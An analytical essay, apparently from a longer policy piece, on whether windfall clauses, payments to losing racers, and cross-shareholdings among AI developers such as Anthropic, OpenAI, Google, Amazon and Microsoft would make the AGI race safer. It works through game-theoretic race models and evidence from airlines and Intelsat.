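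Conduct under pressure is often better evidence than a statement of purpose. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). If Murati's account is accurate, OpenAI's founding ideals were a poor guide to how its leader would later behave, but we can't tell from her account whether the reason was money, the wish to be first or something else.

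### What governments say they want

Governments cite both wealth and power as reasons to lead in AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called unchallenged technological dominance a matter of national security. It also predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and benefit economically and militarily.

China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry's output, but it described AI as a new focus of international competition and linked it to national security. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolize the technology.

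Officials write such plans partly to win budgets, encourage companies and impress other governments, so we can't tell from the plans how they would respond to a private offer. A government might settle for less than the dominance it talks about, or talk about cooperation while trying to catch up. The economic targets at least suggest that both countries want money, among other things.

American controls on chip exports are stronger evidence, because they have reduced American chipmakers' sales. Since 2022 the United States has stopped its companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China. The government was evidently willing to give up some income to preserve a lead. This evidence is limited, though, because chipmakers bear most of the cost and American AI developers benefit from weaker competition.

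The same concern would make it hard for Washington to send a rival large dividends. If Birch's government received $100 billion a year from Alder's profits, it could spend the money on weapons or on its own AI project. The more useful the payment was to Birch, the more it would worry the officials who had to approve it. Bostrom suggests adding arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts to open investment where stronger assurances are possible. These would address the fear directly but would be much harder to negotiate than a sale of shares.

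A government's public plans can also intensify a race, whether or not they reveal its true aims. In July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about Beijing's goals for 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. He suggested that this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course, and Brockman agreed completely.

### Why money could still matter

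Money buys influence, so the objection separates money from control too sharply. With a large enough income from Alder, Birch's owners could fund research, support political causes, buy computing power and build communities that live by their own ideals. Even the person with 10 solar systems would presumably decide what happened in them. For racers who want more of something good, a share of the wealth would therefore also bring control over part of the future.

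This works only for things that Alder allows Birch to buy. Alder's government might let Birch buy medicines but not the AI that runs an army. Voting shares would give Birch more direct influence, but the leading companies have mostly withheld them from outsiders.

Another reply is that founders who want control still need investors' money. OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that building AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing. By its account, Musk thought it was impossible for the nonprofit to raise that much. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and investors who expected a return then supplied far more money than donors had.

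Many employees also care about pay. In early 2016, OpenAI was recruiting a researcher who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook and hesitated to take a large pay cut. Another candidate said money was not the main concern but wanted to be able to afford a house near San Francisco. Musk said to do whatever it took to get the best people, because otherwise DeepMind would beat OpenAI.

So a pledge could slow Alder even if its founders cared only about control. If investors expected to keep half as much of the profits, they would pay less for new shares, and Alder could buy fewer chips and hire fewer engineers. The pledge would have to be large, since OpenAI attracted plenty of investors despite capping their returns. Birch would have to make a similar pledge, or investors could move their money there.

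A national project is much less exposed to this pressure. If Birch is owned by its government, it can pay for chips and engineers out of taxes and doesn't need to promise investors anything. A pledge that cut Alder's budget would then give Birch a chance to catch up, and Alder's government might spend public money to prevent that.

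## Whether a smaller prize makes racers more careful

Besides shrinking Alder's budget, a pledge might make its managers more careful, because a smaller prize leaves them less to gain by hurrying. But it also leaves them less to lose in a disaster. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of AI races that help show which effect is stronger.

### Capability, safety and enmity

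Many of these models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In it, each team has a capability, which measures how fast it could build AGI if it took no precautions. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

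A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Alder's capability is 0.2 higher than Birch's, both companies know this, and enmity is 0.5. To overtake Alder, Birch has to set its safety level at least 0.2 lower. If Alder chose a safety level of 0.6, Birch could win with just under 0.4, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Letting Alder win would give it only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so Birch would cut its precautions and overtake. Alder therefore has to lower its own safety level, s, until Birch no longer gains by overtaking:

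s − 0.2 = (1 − 0.5) × s, so s = 0.40.

For any lead Δ, the same reasoning gives a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore rises with the lead and falls with enmity. In this example, Alder wins with a 60% chance of disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.40 and Birch's is 0.20, although both would do better if Alder could be careful without losing the race.

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than risk-taking. With two teams, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give a 23% chance of disaster if everyone knows everyone's capability. With five teams, the chance is 45%, because the leader is usually less far ahead.

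This race is more dangerous when the teams know their own and each other's capabilities. If each of the two teams knew only its own capability, the risk would be 19%, and if neither team knew either capability, the risk would be zero. If a team can see exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much safety it must give up to win.

### Adding a pledge

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds two numbers to this model. The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. The other, e_wc, measures how much the companies dislike the recipients. At 0 they value the donation as highly as keeping the money, and at 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

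The winner now values a safe victory at 1 − τe_wc. The loser values it at (1 − τ)(1 − e) for the part that its rival keeps, plus τ(1 − e_wc) for the part that goes to the recipients. The difference between these two values is e(1 − τ). Birch's temptation to overtake depends on how large this difference is compared with the winner's payoff, so the companies behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τe_wc).

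The table applies this to Alder's lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. It sets e_wc at 0.2, which means the companies view the recipients fairly favorably. The second row uses the 9.8% that a company with a $5 trillion profit would owe under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative brackets.

| Pledged share | Effective enmity | Winner's safety level | Alder's payoff | Birch's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
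| 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9.8% | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Alder more than doubles its expected payoff by pledging about 65% of the prize, because winning for certain and keeping a third of the money is worth more to it than a 40% chance of keeping everything. Pledging more than that lowers Alder's payoff without adding safety. The 2020 brackets would barely change the race, even in a model with only a divisible prize and promises that everyone keeps.

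### Why it matters who gets the money

The size of the prize has no effect of its own in this model, because having less to gain and less to lose cancel out. If Alder and Birch both promised to burn half the prize, e_wc would be 1, effective enmity would stay at 0.5 and the safety level would stay at 0.40. The pledge works in the table only because Birch's leaders get something they value when Alder wins.

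This weakens the simplest argument for a windfall clause, that people hurry less for a smaller reward. To owners who care only about their own wealth, the half that goes to the public is the same as money lost.

But the effects only cancel exactly because Bova and colleagues treat everything the racers could lose as part of the prize. In their model, when the winner gives away half the prize, the value the loser gets from the winner's remaining success also halves. Real owners have lives, families and existing fortunes, which they would keep if a rival won safely but lose in a disaster.

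Suppose these things account for half the value of a safe victory and the prize for the other half. The winner of a safe race still gets 1 and the loser 0.5, so the safety level without a pledge is 0.40, as before. If both companies promise to burn half the prize, the winner gets 0.75 and the loser still gets 0.5. Birch then compares 0.75 × (s − 0.2) with 0.5 × s, so Alder can raise its safety level to 0.60 before Birch wants to overtake.

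A smaller prize therefore makes racers more careful if they believe a disaster would be much worse for them than losing. Most investors and employees presumably believe this. Elon Musk had less reason to see a difference between losing and a disaster, because he feared that Google's AI would destroy humanity.

### Whether the companies would sign

Bova and colleagues first consider companies that must decide whether to sign a windfall clause before anyone knows who will lead. If they pledge the entire prize, each company gets the same payoff whether it wins or loses, so none has a reason to cut corners, and each has an expected payoff of 1 − e_wc. With two companies, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, each company's expected payoff without a clause is about 0.58, so signing is worthwhile as long as e_wc is no more than about 0.4.

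Danger usually makes signing more attractive, because the companies expect less from racing without a clause. In the race between five companies, each can expect a payoff of only about 0.33 without one, so each does better by pledging everything for any e_wc up to about 0.67. The companies would sign even if they liked the recipients less than they liked each other.

They might also sign once they know who is ahead. In the table, Alder signed knowing it would win, and it still gained from the clause. But if its lead were 0.5 instead of 0.2, it could be completely safe without any pledge, and signing would only cost it money.

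Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that sign a windfall clause early would rarely want to withdraw when they learn more. This seems too optimistic for their main example. If two companies' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, they differ by at least 0.5 in 56% of cases, and in all these cases the leader would rather leave the clause. Its departure wouldn't make the race more dangerous, since its lead is large enough for it to be fully safe anyway, but the public would lose the windfall.

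### Why everyone has to join

A company would benefit from a safer race even if only its competitors had pledged their profits, so it might wait for them to sign. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues use an assurance contract, which takes effect only when enough people have joined. In their version, the winner pays only if every competitor has signed. Alder can then sign without fear of giving money away while Birch keeps all of its own, and each company only has to compare a race in which everyone has pledged with one in which nobody has.

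The rule also gives every competitor a veto. If one government project refused to sign, or a new company entered the race and didn't sign, nobody would owe anything.

A one-sided pledge might be better than none. If Alder alone promised half the prize, Birch would value a safe victory by Alder at 0.65 instead of 0.5. Alder could then raise its safety level to 0.57 (the solution to s − 0.2 = 0.65s), and its expected payoff would rise from 0.40 to 0.51. Alder would still prefer a joint pledge, which would raise its payoff to 0.65. The calculation assumes that investors don't respond to Alder's promise by moving their money to Birch, which could eliminate Alder's lead.

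### When most of the prize is control

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize is divisible and fungible, meaning that the winner can give away any fraction of it and one part is as good as another. They say the prize could be profit, market share or economic power. The assumption holds for profit but not for most kinds of control. If Alder's AI lets its country disarm every rival, Alder can't give a charity 65% of that power.

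Suppose 80% of the prize is control that nobody can pledge, and 20% is money. If Alder and Birch pledged all the money, their pledged share would still be only 0.2. With the same lead, enmity and recipients as before, effective enmity would fall from 0.50 to 0.42, and the safety level would rise from 0.40 to 0.48. Even if the companies valued the donation as highly as their own profits, the safety level would rise only to 0.50. Applying the 9.8% rate to the money alone would produce a safety level of 0.41.

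Nobody knows what share of the real prize is money. In this example, money would have to make up about 65% of the prize for a pledge of money to make Alder completely safe.

The result also depends on whether Birch minds Alder getting the money, the control, or both. The figure of 0.48 assumes it minds both equally. If Birch minded only Alder's control, a pledge of all the money would lower the safety level slightly, to 0.38, because it would not reduce Birch's fear and would make a safe outcome a little less valuable to both. If money in Alder's hands were instead worth nothing to Birch, the pledge would raise the safety level to 0.64. A pledge could therefore do some good even when most of the prize is control, but it would help least with rivals who mainly fear the winner's control, and these are the rivals skeptics worry about most.

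### Paying the loser directly

A pledge to share a windfall with the public benefits a rival only by funding causes the rival cares about or through its citizens' small share of the money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) considers paying the losing side directly. Tan also calls this a windfall clause, though the money goes to the other racer instead of to humanity.

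In Tan's model, two countries can each release an AGI, and a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. Each country compares going first with letting its rival go first. The expected harm from a disaster is the same in both cases, so even a very large danger deters neither country.

For example, suppose it costs 1 to release the AGI, a disaster would cost each country 10, and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. If the winner takes everything, going first is better than coming second whenever the AGI is worth more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. But the country that releases it can expect to gain overall only if it is worth more than 3.75, and the two countries together can expect to gain only if it is worth more than 6.25. Between 1.25 and 3.75, a range Tan calls the suicide region, each country would release the AGI despite expecting an overall loss, simply to avoid coming second.

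Giving the loser part of the prize raises the value at which anyone wants to go first. If p is the chance that the AGI is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each country and I the cost of the release, the share that makes the countries wait until they would gain together is

S* = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D).

In the example, this share is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. If a disaster cost 100 instead of 10, the share would be about 49%. It never exceeds half, because with an equal split neither country gains by going first.

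A pledge to the public would do less. If the winner gave away half the prize, the citizens of a rival the size of the United States would receive 2% of the total. The AGI would then have to be worth about 2.6 before anyone wanted to go first, which is about twice the original 1.25 but far below 6.25. A treaty that paid the loser 40% would work better in the model, though the winning government would be financing its main rival.

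Even a generous payment may not stop a racer that believes its AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose Alder's leaders think their AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and Birch's has a 70% chance. They would then expect going first to reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. Because they count a disaster as a loss of 10, that reduction is worth 1 to them, which covers the whole cost of the release. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. Alder would still prefer to go first even if the two sides split the prize equally. OpenAI's founders had a similar motive when they set out to build AGI before Google did.

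Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting achieves nothing because the rival will go ahead anyway. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, cooperation can last if the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. A payment to the loser would help by reducing that advantage.

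Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that a scheme like Tan's needs an outside authority that can enforce it, and that no such authority exists above states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary scheme in which an intermediary arranges for developers to share computing power and data, charges them a fee, and spends the fee on safety research. But these deals would also speed up AI development, so the plan works only if the research makes AI safer without making it much more capable.

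### When fear of disaster is enough

Shared danger does deter racers in some models, and a payment to the loser can then matter in a different way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be greater than 1. A transfer from winner to loser would reduce W, the winner's advantage.

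In a simplified version, two equally capable states have both paused, so each has an even chance of eventually winning. A state that broke the pause would certainly win unless a catastrophe happened first. Breaking the pause is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and keeping it is worth 1 − W/2. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), both states keep the pause only if they think a catastrophe would be at least 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold drops to 1.3 times.

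This fits the earlier calculation in which Alder's owners had lives and fortunes outside the race. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, enmity here equals W/(1 + C), so a state that fears catastrophe more behaves like one that minds losing less. Sharing the money can add to the effect of that fear. But Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which both states would prefer a joint pause and still race, because neither trusts the other to stop. A smaller winner's advantage makes those conditions rarer, but it doesn't create trust between the states.

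Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that companies may hold back even without transfers. In their model, two firms earn profits continuously, more when they are ahead and less when they are behind, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the risk grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race forever. If it is high, constant racing is not stable, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

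A flat pledge of half of all profits would make no difference to these firms, because it would halve both what they gain by racing and what they lose in a disaster. A windfall clause with rising rates might help, since it would take the largest share from a firm that got far ahead and leave ordinary profits alone.

Models differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer, which matters because any pledge to share profits needs some openness about what companies are doing. Armstrong and colleagues find that racers are more reckless when they know each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival reacts. Openness is probably more useful than Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests, because their racers choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other as real companies do. Tan expects monitoring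 to calm a race until somebody is close to AGI and then to set off a sprint. Giving the loser a share of the prize could make that sprint less tempting.

### How large a cut would matter

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives a numerical example of a race between three companies. The companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each spends half its computing power on making its AI more capable, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

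Gan first sets the prize for commercial leadership at half of what the three companies would be worth at the end. They keep the other half whoever leads, unless a catastrophe destroys it. When Gan reduces the prize to a quarter of the total, each company cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 8.4%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%. If speed no longer affects who gets the prize, the risk is 12%.

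The companies respond so strongly because most of their hurry comes from the prize. With the original prize, a company accepts another month of delay only if the slower pace removes a lot of danger, at least 8.3 on Gan's scale. The prize accounts for 7.5 of that. The smaller prize lowers the threshold to about 4.5. Because each company has something to lose besides the prize, a smaller prize helps even if nobody cares where the rest of the money goes.

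This result requires a large cut. For the prize to fall from half of the total to a quarter while everything else keeps its value, it has to shrink by two-thirds. That is close to the 65% that made Alder safe, though the two models measure different things, and nearly seven times the 9.8% in the illustrative clause.

Gan also tests raising all three companies' safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power. This lowers the risk only to 53.6%, because the companies respond by developing AI faster. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race.

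These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose how strongly speed affects the chance of winning so that the companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, which guarantees that the prize matters a great deal. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference between racing and a common speed limit if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but 44% if that chance is 25%. The rest comes from the companies ignoring the danger they create for each other.

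Gan's results also suggest why joint promises matter. If one company almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the one from a rule that binds all three.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about one company acting alone. In their model, rivals should slow down if a competitor credibly commits to more caution, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. Gan finds that rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down when the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, but by speeding up when it is small. If Gan is right, a pledge that shrank the prize could make companies less likely to slow down when a rival does, though all of them would be going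 more slowly to begin with.

Sharing could also make companies wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies sometimes delay to learn from a competitor's experiments. Guaranteeing the loser a share would make waiting even more attractive. The delay seems worth accepting when hurrying could cause human extinction, but the people it harms would include patients waiting for a medicine that AGI might discover.

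### What the models leave out

None of these models separates the effect of money on the race from the effect of control. Armstrong and colleagues use one number for everything that makes losing unpleasant, and Roussel and colleagues use one number for the winner's whole advantage. The calculation with 80% control shows how much the result depends on the split between money and control, but the 80% is a guess, and the evidence about what racers want is too mixed to provide a measured figure.

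The models also treat each company or country as a single person with one payoff. But a company's investors lose the most from a pledge, and they may have little say in how fast the company moves. Bova and colleagues list other cases their work does not cover, including races with several winners, clauses that companies renegotiate during the race, and competitors that are not firms.

People may not behave as the equations predict either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This partly supports the older model, in which Birch's temptation to overtake determines how careful Alder can be. The results also suggest that a sharing scheme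 has to appeal to whoever is losing, and that a company's reaction may depend on its rival's last move as well as on the final payout.

The calculations above also assume that the winner pays what it pledged. If Alder and Birch each thought there was only a 50% chance of that, a 65% pledge would affect them like a pledge of about 33% that was sure to be paid, and Alder's safety level would be 0.55 instead of 1.

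## Whether owning part of a rival makes a competitor hold back

Shares in a rival can pay the loser of a race without a charity or treaty to pass the money on. Let V be the prize. If the owners of Alder and Birch each hold a fraction x of the other company, the winner's owners get (1 − x)V and the loser's get xV, a gap of (1 − 2x)V. In the earlier example, x was 20%, so the gap was 0.6V. Gan's three companies slowed sharply when their prize shrank by two-thirds. To narrow the gap that much, the owners of each company would have to hold a third of the other. If they held half, the gap would disappear, because the companies would in effect have merged.

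Most large holdings in AI today run one way. Suppose Birch's owners hold 14% of Alder, and Alder's other owners hold none of Birch. Birch's owners get V if Birch wins and 0.14V if Alder wins, so the gap between winning and losing is 0.86V for them. Alder's other owners get 0.86V if Alder wins and nothing if it loses, so their gap is also 0.86V.

The 14% stake in Alder gives Birch's owners less reason to hold back when there are more competitors. If a third company is as likely as Alder to beat Birch, the stake pays out in only half of the cases in which Birch loses. Losing is then worth 0.07V to Birch's owners on average, which is 0.93V less than winning.

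Owning part of a rival changes the race only if the people who gain from the shares also decide how fast to go. Suppose pension funds own large parts of both companies, while Birch's chief executive owns 2% of Birch and none of Alder. The executive gets 0.02V if Birch wins and nothing if it loses, whatever the pension funds own. The funds could vote for a slower pace, or stop paying the executive mainly in Birch's shares, but they would need enough votes and a reason to make the effort.

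### Airlines with the same owners

Economists have looked for this effect in other industries. The best-known study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu; working paper 2014, published 2018), is about American airlines, many of which have the same large investors. It starts with the standard index of market concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A route split evenly between two airlines scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The study then adds points for overlapping ownership.

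Common ownership added about 2,000 points to the index. Under the guidelines of the time, American authorities presumed that a merger would increase market power if it added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market.

The study followed fares on each route from 2001 to 2014. Comparing each route with itself over time removes lasting differences between routes, such as distance. Fares tended to rise on routes where common ownership rose, and the average fare was about 3 to 7% higher than it would have been with separate owners. The pattern remained when the study used only the ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large investor, Barclays Global Investors. BlackRock presumably didn't buy it to influence fares on particular routes, so something other than common ownership is less likely to explain the pattern.

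In a draft of *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) called the loss of competition a "hidden social cost" of having the same investors in every company. In an AI race, less competition could be a benefit.

Other economists dispute the result. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone argue that it comes from the market shares in the index, not from ownership. If an airline cuts flights on a route, market shares and fares can both change even though nobody has bought or sold stock. The original team rejects the tests behind this argument. Critics also ask how an investor's interests would influence the people who set fares, since most managers' pay depends on their own airline. Tecu (2021) described the original study as "potentially the first empirical evidence" of harm from common ownership in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*.

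The effect may also depend on what else the investors own. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, by José Azar and Xavier Vives, found that fares rose when airlines shared more owners with each other but fell when they shared more owners with companies in other industries. Common ownership by the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares. One explanation is that these funds own shares in nearly every large company, including those that buy plane tickets for their staff, so losses at those companies offset the funds' gains from expensive flights.

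Index funds are in a similar position in AI. They own part of the developers, but they own much more of the companies that hope to use AI, which want it to be cheap and available soon. The funds would also lose nearly everything in a disaster. They could therefore benefit from faster development of AI that seems safe and much slower development of AI that doesn't, but to act on that interest, someone at the funds would have to be able to tell the two apart and be willing to intervene.

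Even if the original study is right and fares are 3 to 7% higher, the airlines are holding back only a little. An airline that charges too much can cut its fares the next day, but a developer that pauses for six months may lose the race.

### When shared ownership speeds up research

People who own shares in competing companies have an additional reason to care about research, because one company's discoveries can help another. But a project can also take business from a rival. Suppose a project costs Alder 10 and earns it 14, while taking business worth 20 from Birch. If Alder's owners hold no shares in Birch, they gain 4 and approve the project. If they own 80% of Alder and 20% of Birch, they gain 3.2 from Alder but lose 4 on Birch, so they would rather drop it.

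Suppose another project also costs 10 but earns Alder only 9, while Birch can copy the results and gain 8. Alder's owners would reject it if they held no shares in Birch. If they owned 80% of Alder and 20% of Birch, they would lose 0.8 through Alder and gain 1.6 through Birch, so they would approve it.

López and Vives reached the same conclusion in a 2019 theoretical paper. In their model, overlapping ownership increases research spending if competitors can use enough of the results, and otherwise reduces it. AI research spreads easily, because engineers change jobs and developers study each other's products. Overlapping ownership might therefore lead developers to do more research on making AI more capable. It would also encourage safety research, much of which competitors could use too, so the overall risk could rise or fall.

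Drug companies offer a closer parallel to an AI race. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied drug startups that shared a venture capital investor. When one startup made progress, the investor tended to hold back projects and withhold money at those that had fallen behind, which saved it from paying for similar research twice. Supporters of cross-holdings hope for roughly the same effect in AI. But a venture capitalist often sits on a startup's board and decides whether it gets its next round of money, powers that the public shareholders of an AI company don't have.

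### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft have done

Three large technology companies each own part of a competing AI developer. The table uses Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share and OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The gap is calculated as if the developer were the owner's only rival.

| Owner | Stake | Approximate value | Owner's gap between winning and losing |
|---|---|---|---|
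| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | $161 billion | 0.85V |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | $147 billion | 0.87V |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (March 2026) | $230 billion | 0.73V |

Amazon's stake could grow because Amazon also holds notes that convert into Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reports that full conversion would give Amazon 23.6% of the company. For now, Amazon can convert the notes only while its stake is no more than 12%.

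These investments are large even for Google and Amazon. Google's stake is worth more than the $132 billion that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2025. But neither company has visibly slowed down. Both spent the past three years building models that compete with Anthropic's. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same business customers, and Amazon sells its own Nova models.

Microsoft held back for a while, but its contract with OpenAI required it to. The contract barred Microsoft from trying to build AGI on its own and limited how much computing power it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, called this "a big limitation". Microsoft kept building smaller language models and software for images and voice, as Axios reported in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*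 (2025).

OpenAI's restructuring, completed on October 28, 2025, gave Microsoft a 27% stake (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Nine days later, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence. Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of March 2026 (om.co, 2026, *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI*). In October 2026, Microsoft's AI chief told staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power, according to Ehsan (2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*).

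Microsoft was restrained by a contract that limited its training, and it sped up once the limits were gone, despite its stake of about $230 billion in OpenAI. This suggests that a direct limit on computing power restrains a company more than a shareholding in a rival does. But Microsoft could use OpenAI's models while the limits applied, so it had less need to build its own.

These cases are weak evidence against cross-holdings in general, because nobody knows how fast the three companies would have gone without their stakes. We would also expect only a small effect, since a gap of 0.85V is close to V, and Google and Amazon have other competitors whose success would pay them nothing. A 40% stake in every serious rival might have quite a different effect.

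Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell computing power to the developers they partly own, which gives them a reason to want those developers to go faster. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). If a slowdown at OpenAI halved that revenue for six months, Microsoft would lose $10 billion. Google and Amazon also keep a fee when they sell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. Cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

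These arrangements put pressure on Anthropic too. Its commitments to Google and Amazon average about $28 billion a year, and it must pay "regardless of actual usage". During a six-month pause in training, it would still owe about $14 billion for computing power, some of which it could use for safety tests.

Anthropic also warned investors that its cloud partners may learn things about its business that help their own competing projects. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency. She told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. A company that buys part of a rival may therefore have less reason to race but be better able to.

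### The satellite network that rivals could join

States have shared ownership of an important technology before. In 1964 the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, a network of communications satellites. Members invested in the network, and those who invested more had more votes. The American member, Comsat, started with a share of about 61%.

The Soviet Union could have joined, but a member's investment, and therefore its share of the votes, depended on its international telephone traffic. The Soviet Union had little, so it would have had few votes in a network that an American company dominated. In 1971 it and eight other communist countries founded Intersputnik, a separate network in which each member had one vote.

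Even Intelsat's members sometimes wanted their own technology. France and West Germany built two communications satellites, called Symphonie, and needed American rockets to launch them. The United States agreed to launch them only if the two countries did not use them to compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane. Their investment in Intelsat had given them a share of its income but no control over launches.

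Intelsat still saved many countries from building their own networks. But leaving out the main rival, as Intelsat did, matters more for AI than it did for satellites. A second satellite network did the world no harm, while a second AGI project could do a lot of harm if the two hurried to beat each other.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modeled on Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founding members would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

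If every country qualified, one with 1.4 billion people would get about 0.9% of the shares free. That would reduce the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing from V to 0.991V. It could buy more shares, but the United States would still have a majority. Forethought therefore relies mainly on other incentives. Countries that stopped training would get cheap access to some of the project's AI and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

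### How open investment could speed up a race

Besides giving developers more money for chips, Bostrom's open investment model could lower the cost of raising it. Suppose a data center costs $100 billion and will earn $9 billion a year. The developer won't build it if investors demand a 10% return, but will if access to buyers around the world lets it raise money at 8%. Bostrom expects something like this in the version with a single leading company, whose official support might let it raise money cheaply.

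One reply is that the leading developers already have plenty of money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. If so, the additional $118 billion or so it raised by selling shares in November may not have changed its pace much. But he also puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. The November sales would cover about 15% of those commitments, so the money probably makes some difference.

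Sales to small investors abroad are easier to defend because they raise so little. The shares that went to small European investors in Anthropic's public offering were worth about $805 million, less than 1% of the total. Anthropic could have left those investors out and raised almost the same amount from others. But if a large foreign government bought 20% of a developer in new shares, it might provide hundreds of billions of dollars that the developer couldn't easily find elsewhere.

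Forethought accepts that its proposal would speed up AI, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Forethought would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over the process. A large lead would give developers that control, including the ability to stop and start.

This is a good reply if the money goes to one project and its members stop training advanced models elsewhere. But if Alder and Birch both raise an extra $100 billion, they go faster and stay just as close together, which is nearer to the present situation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would slow the development of the most advanced AI only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also said that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. The money it has raised has evidently not made it feel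 able to slow down alone.

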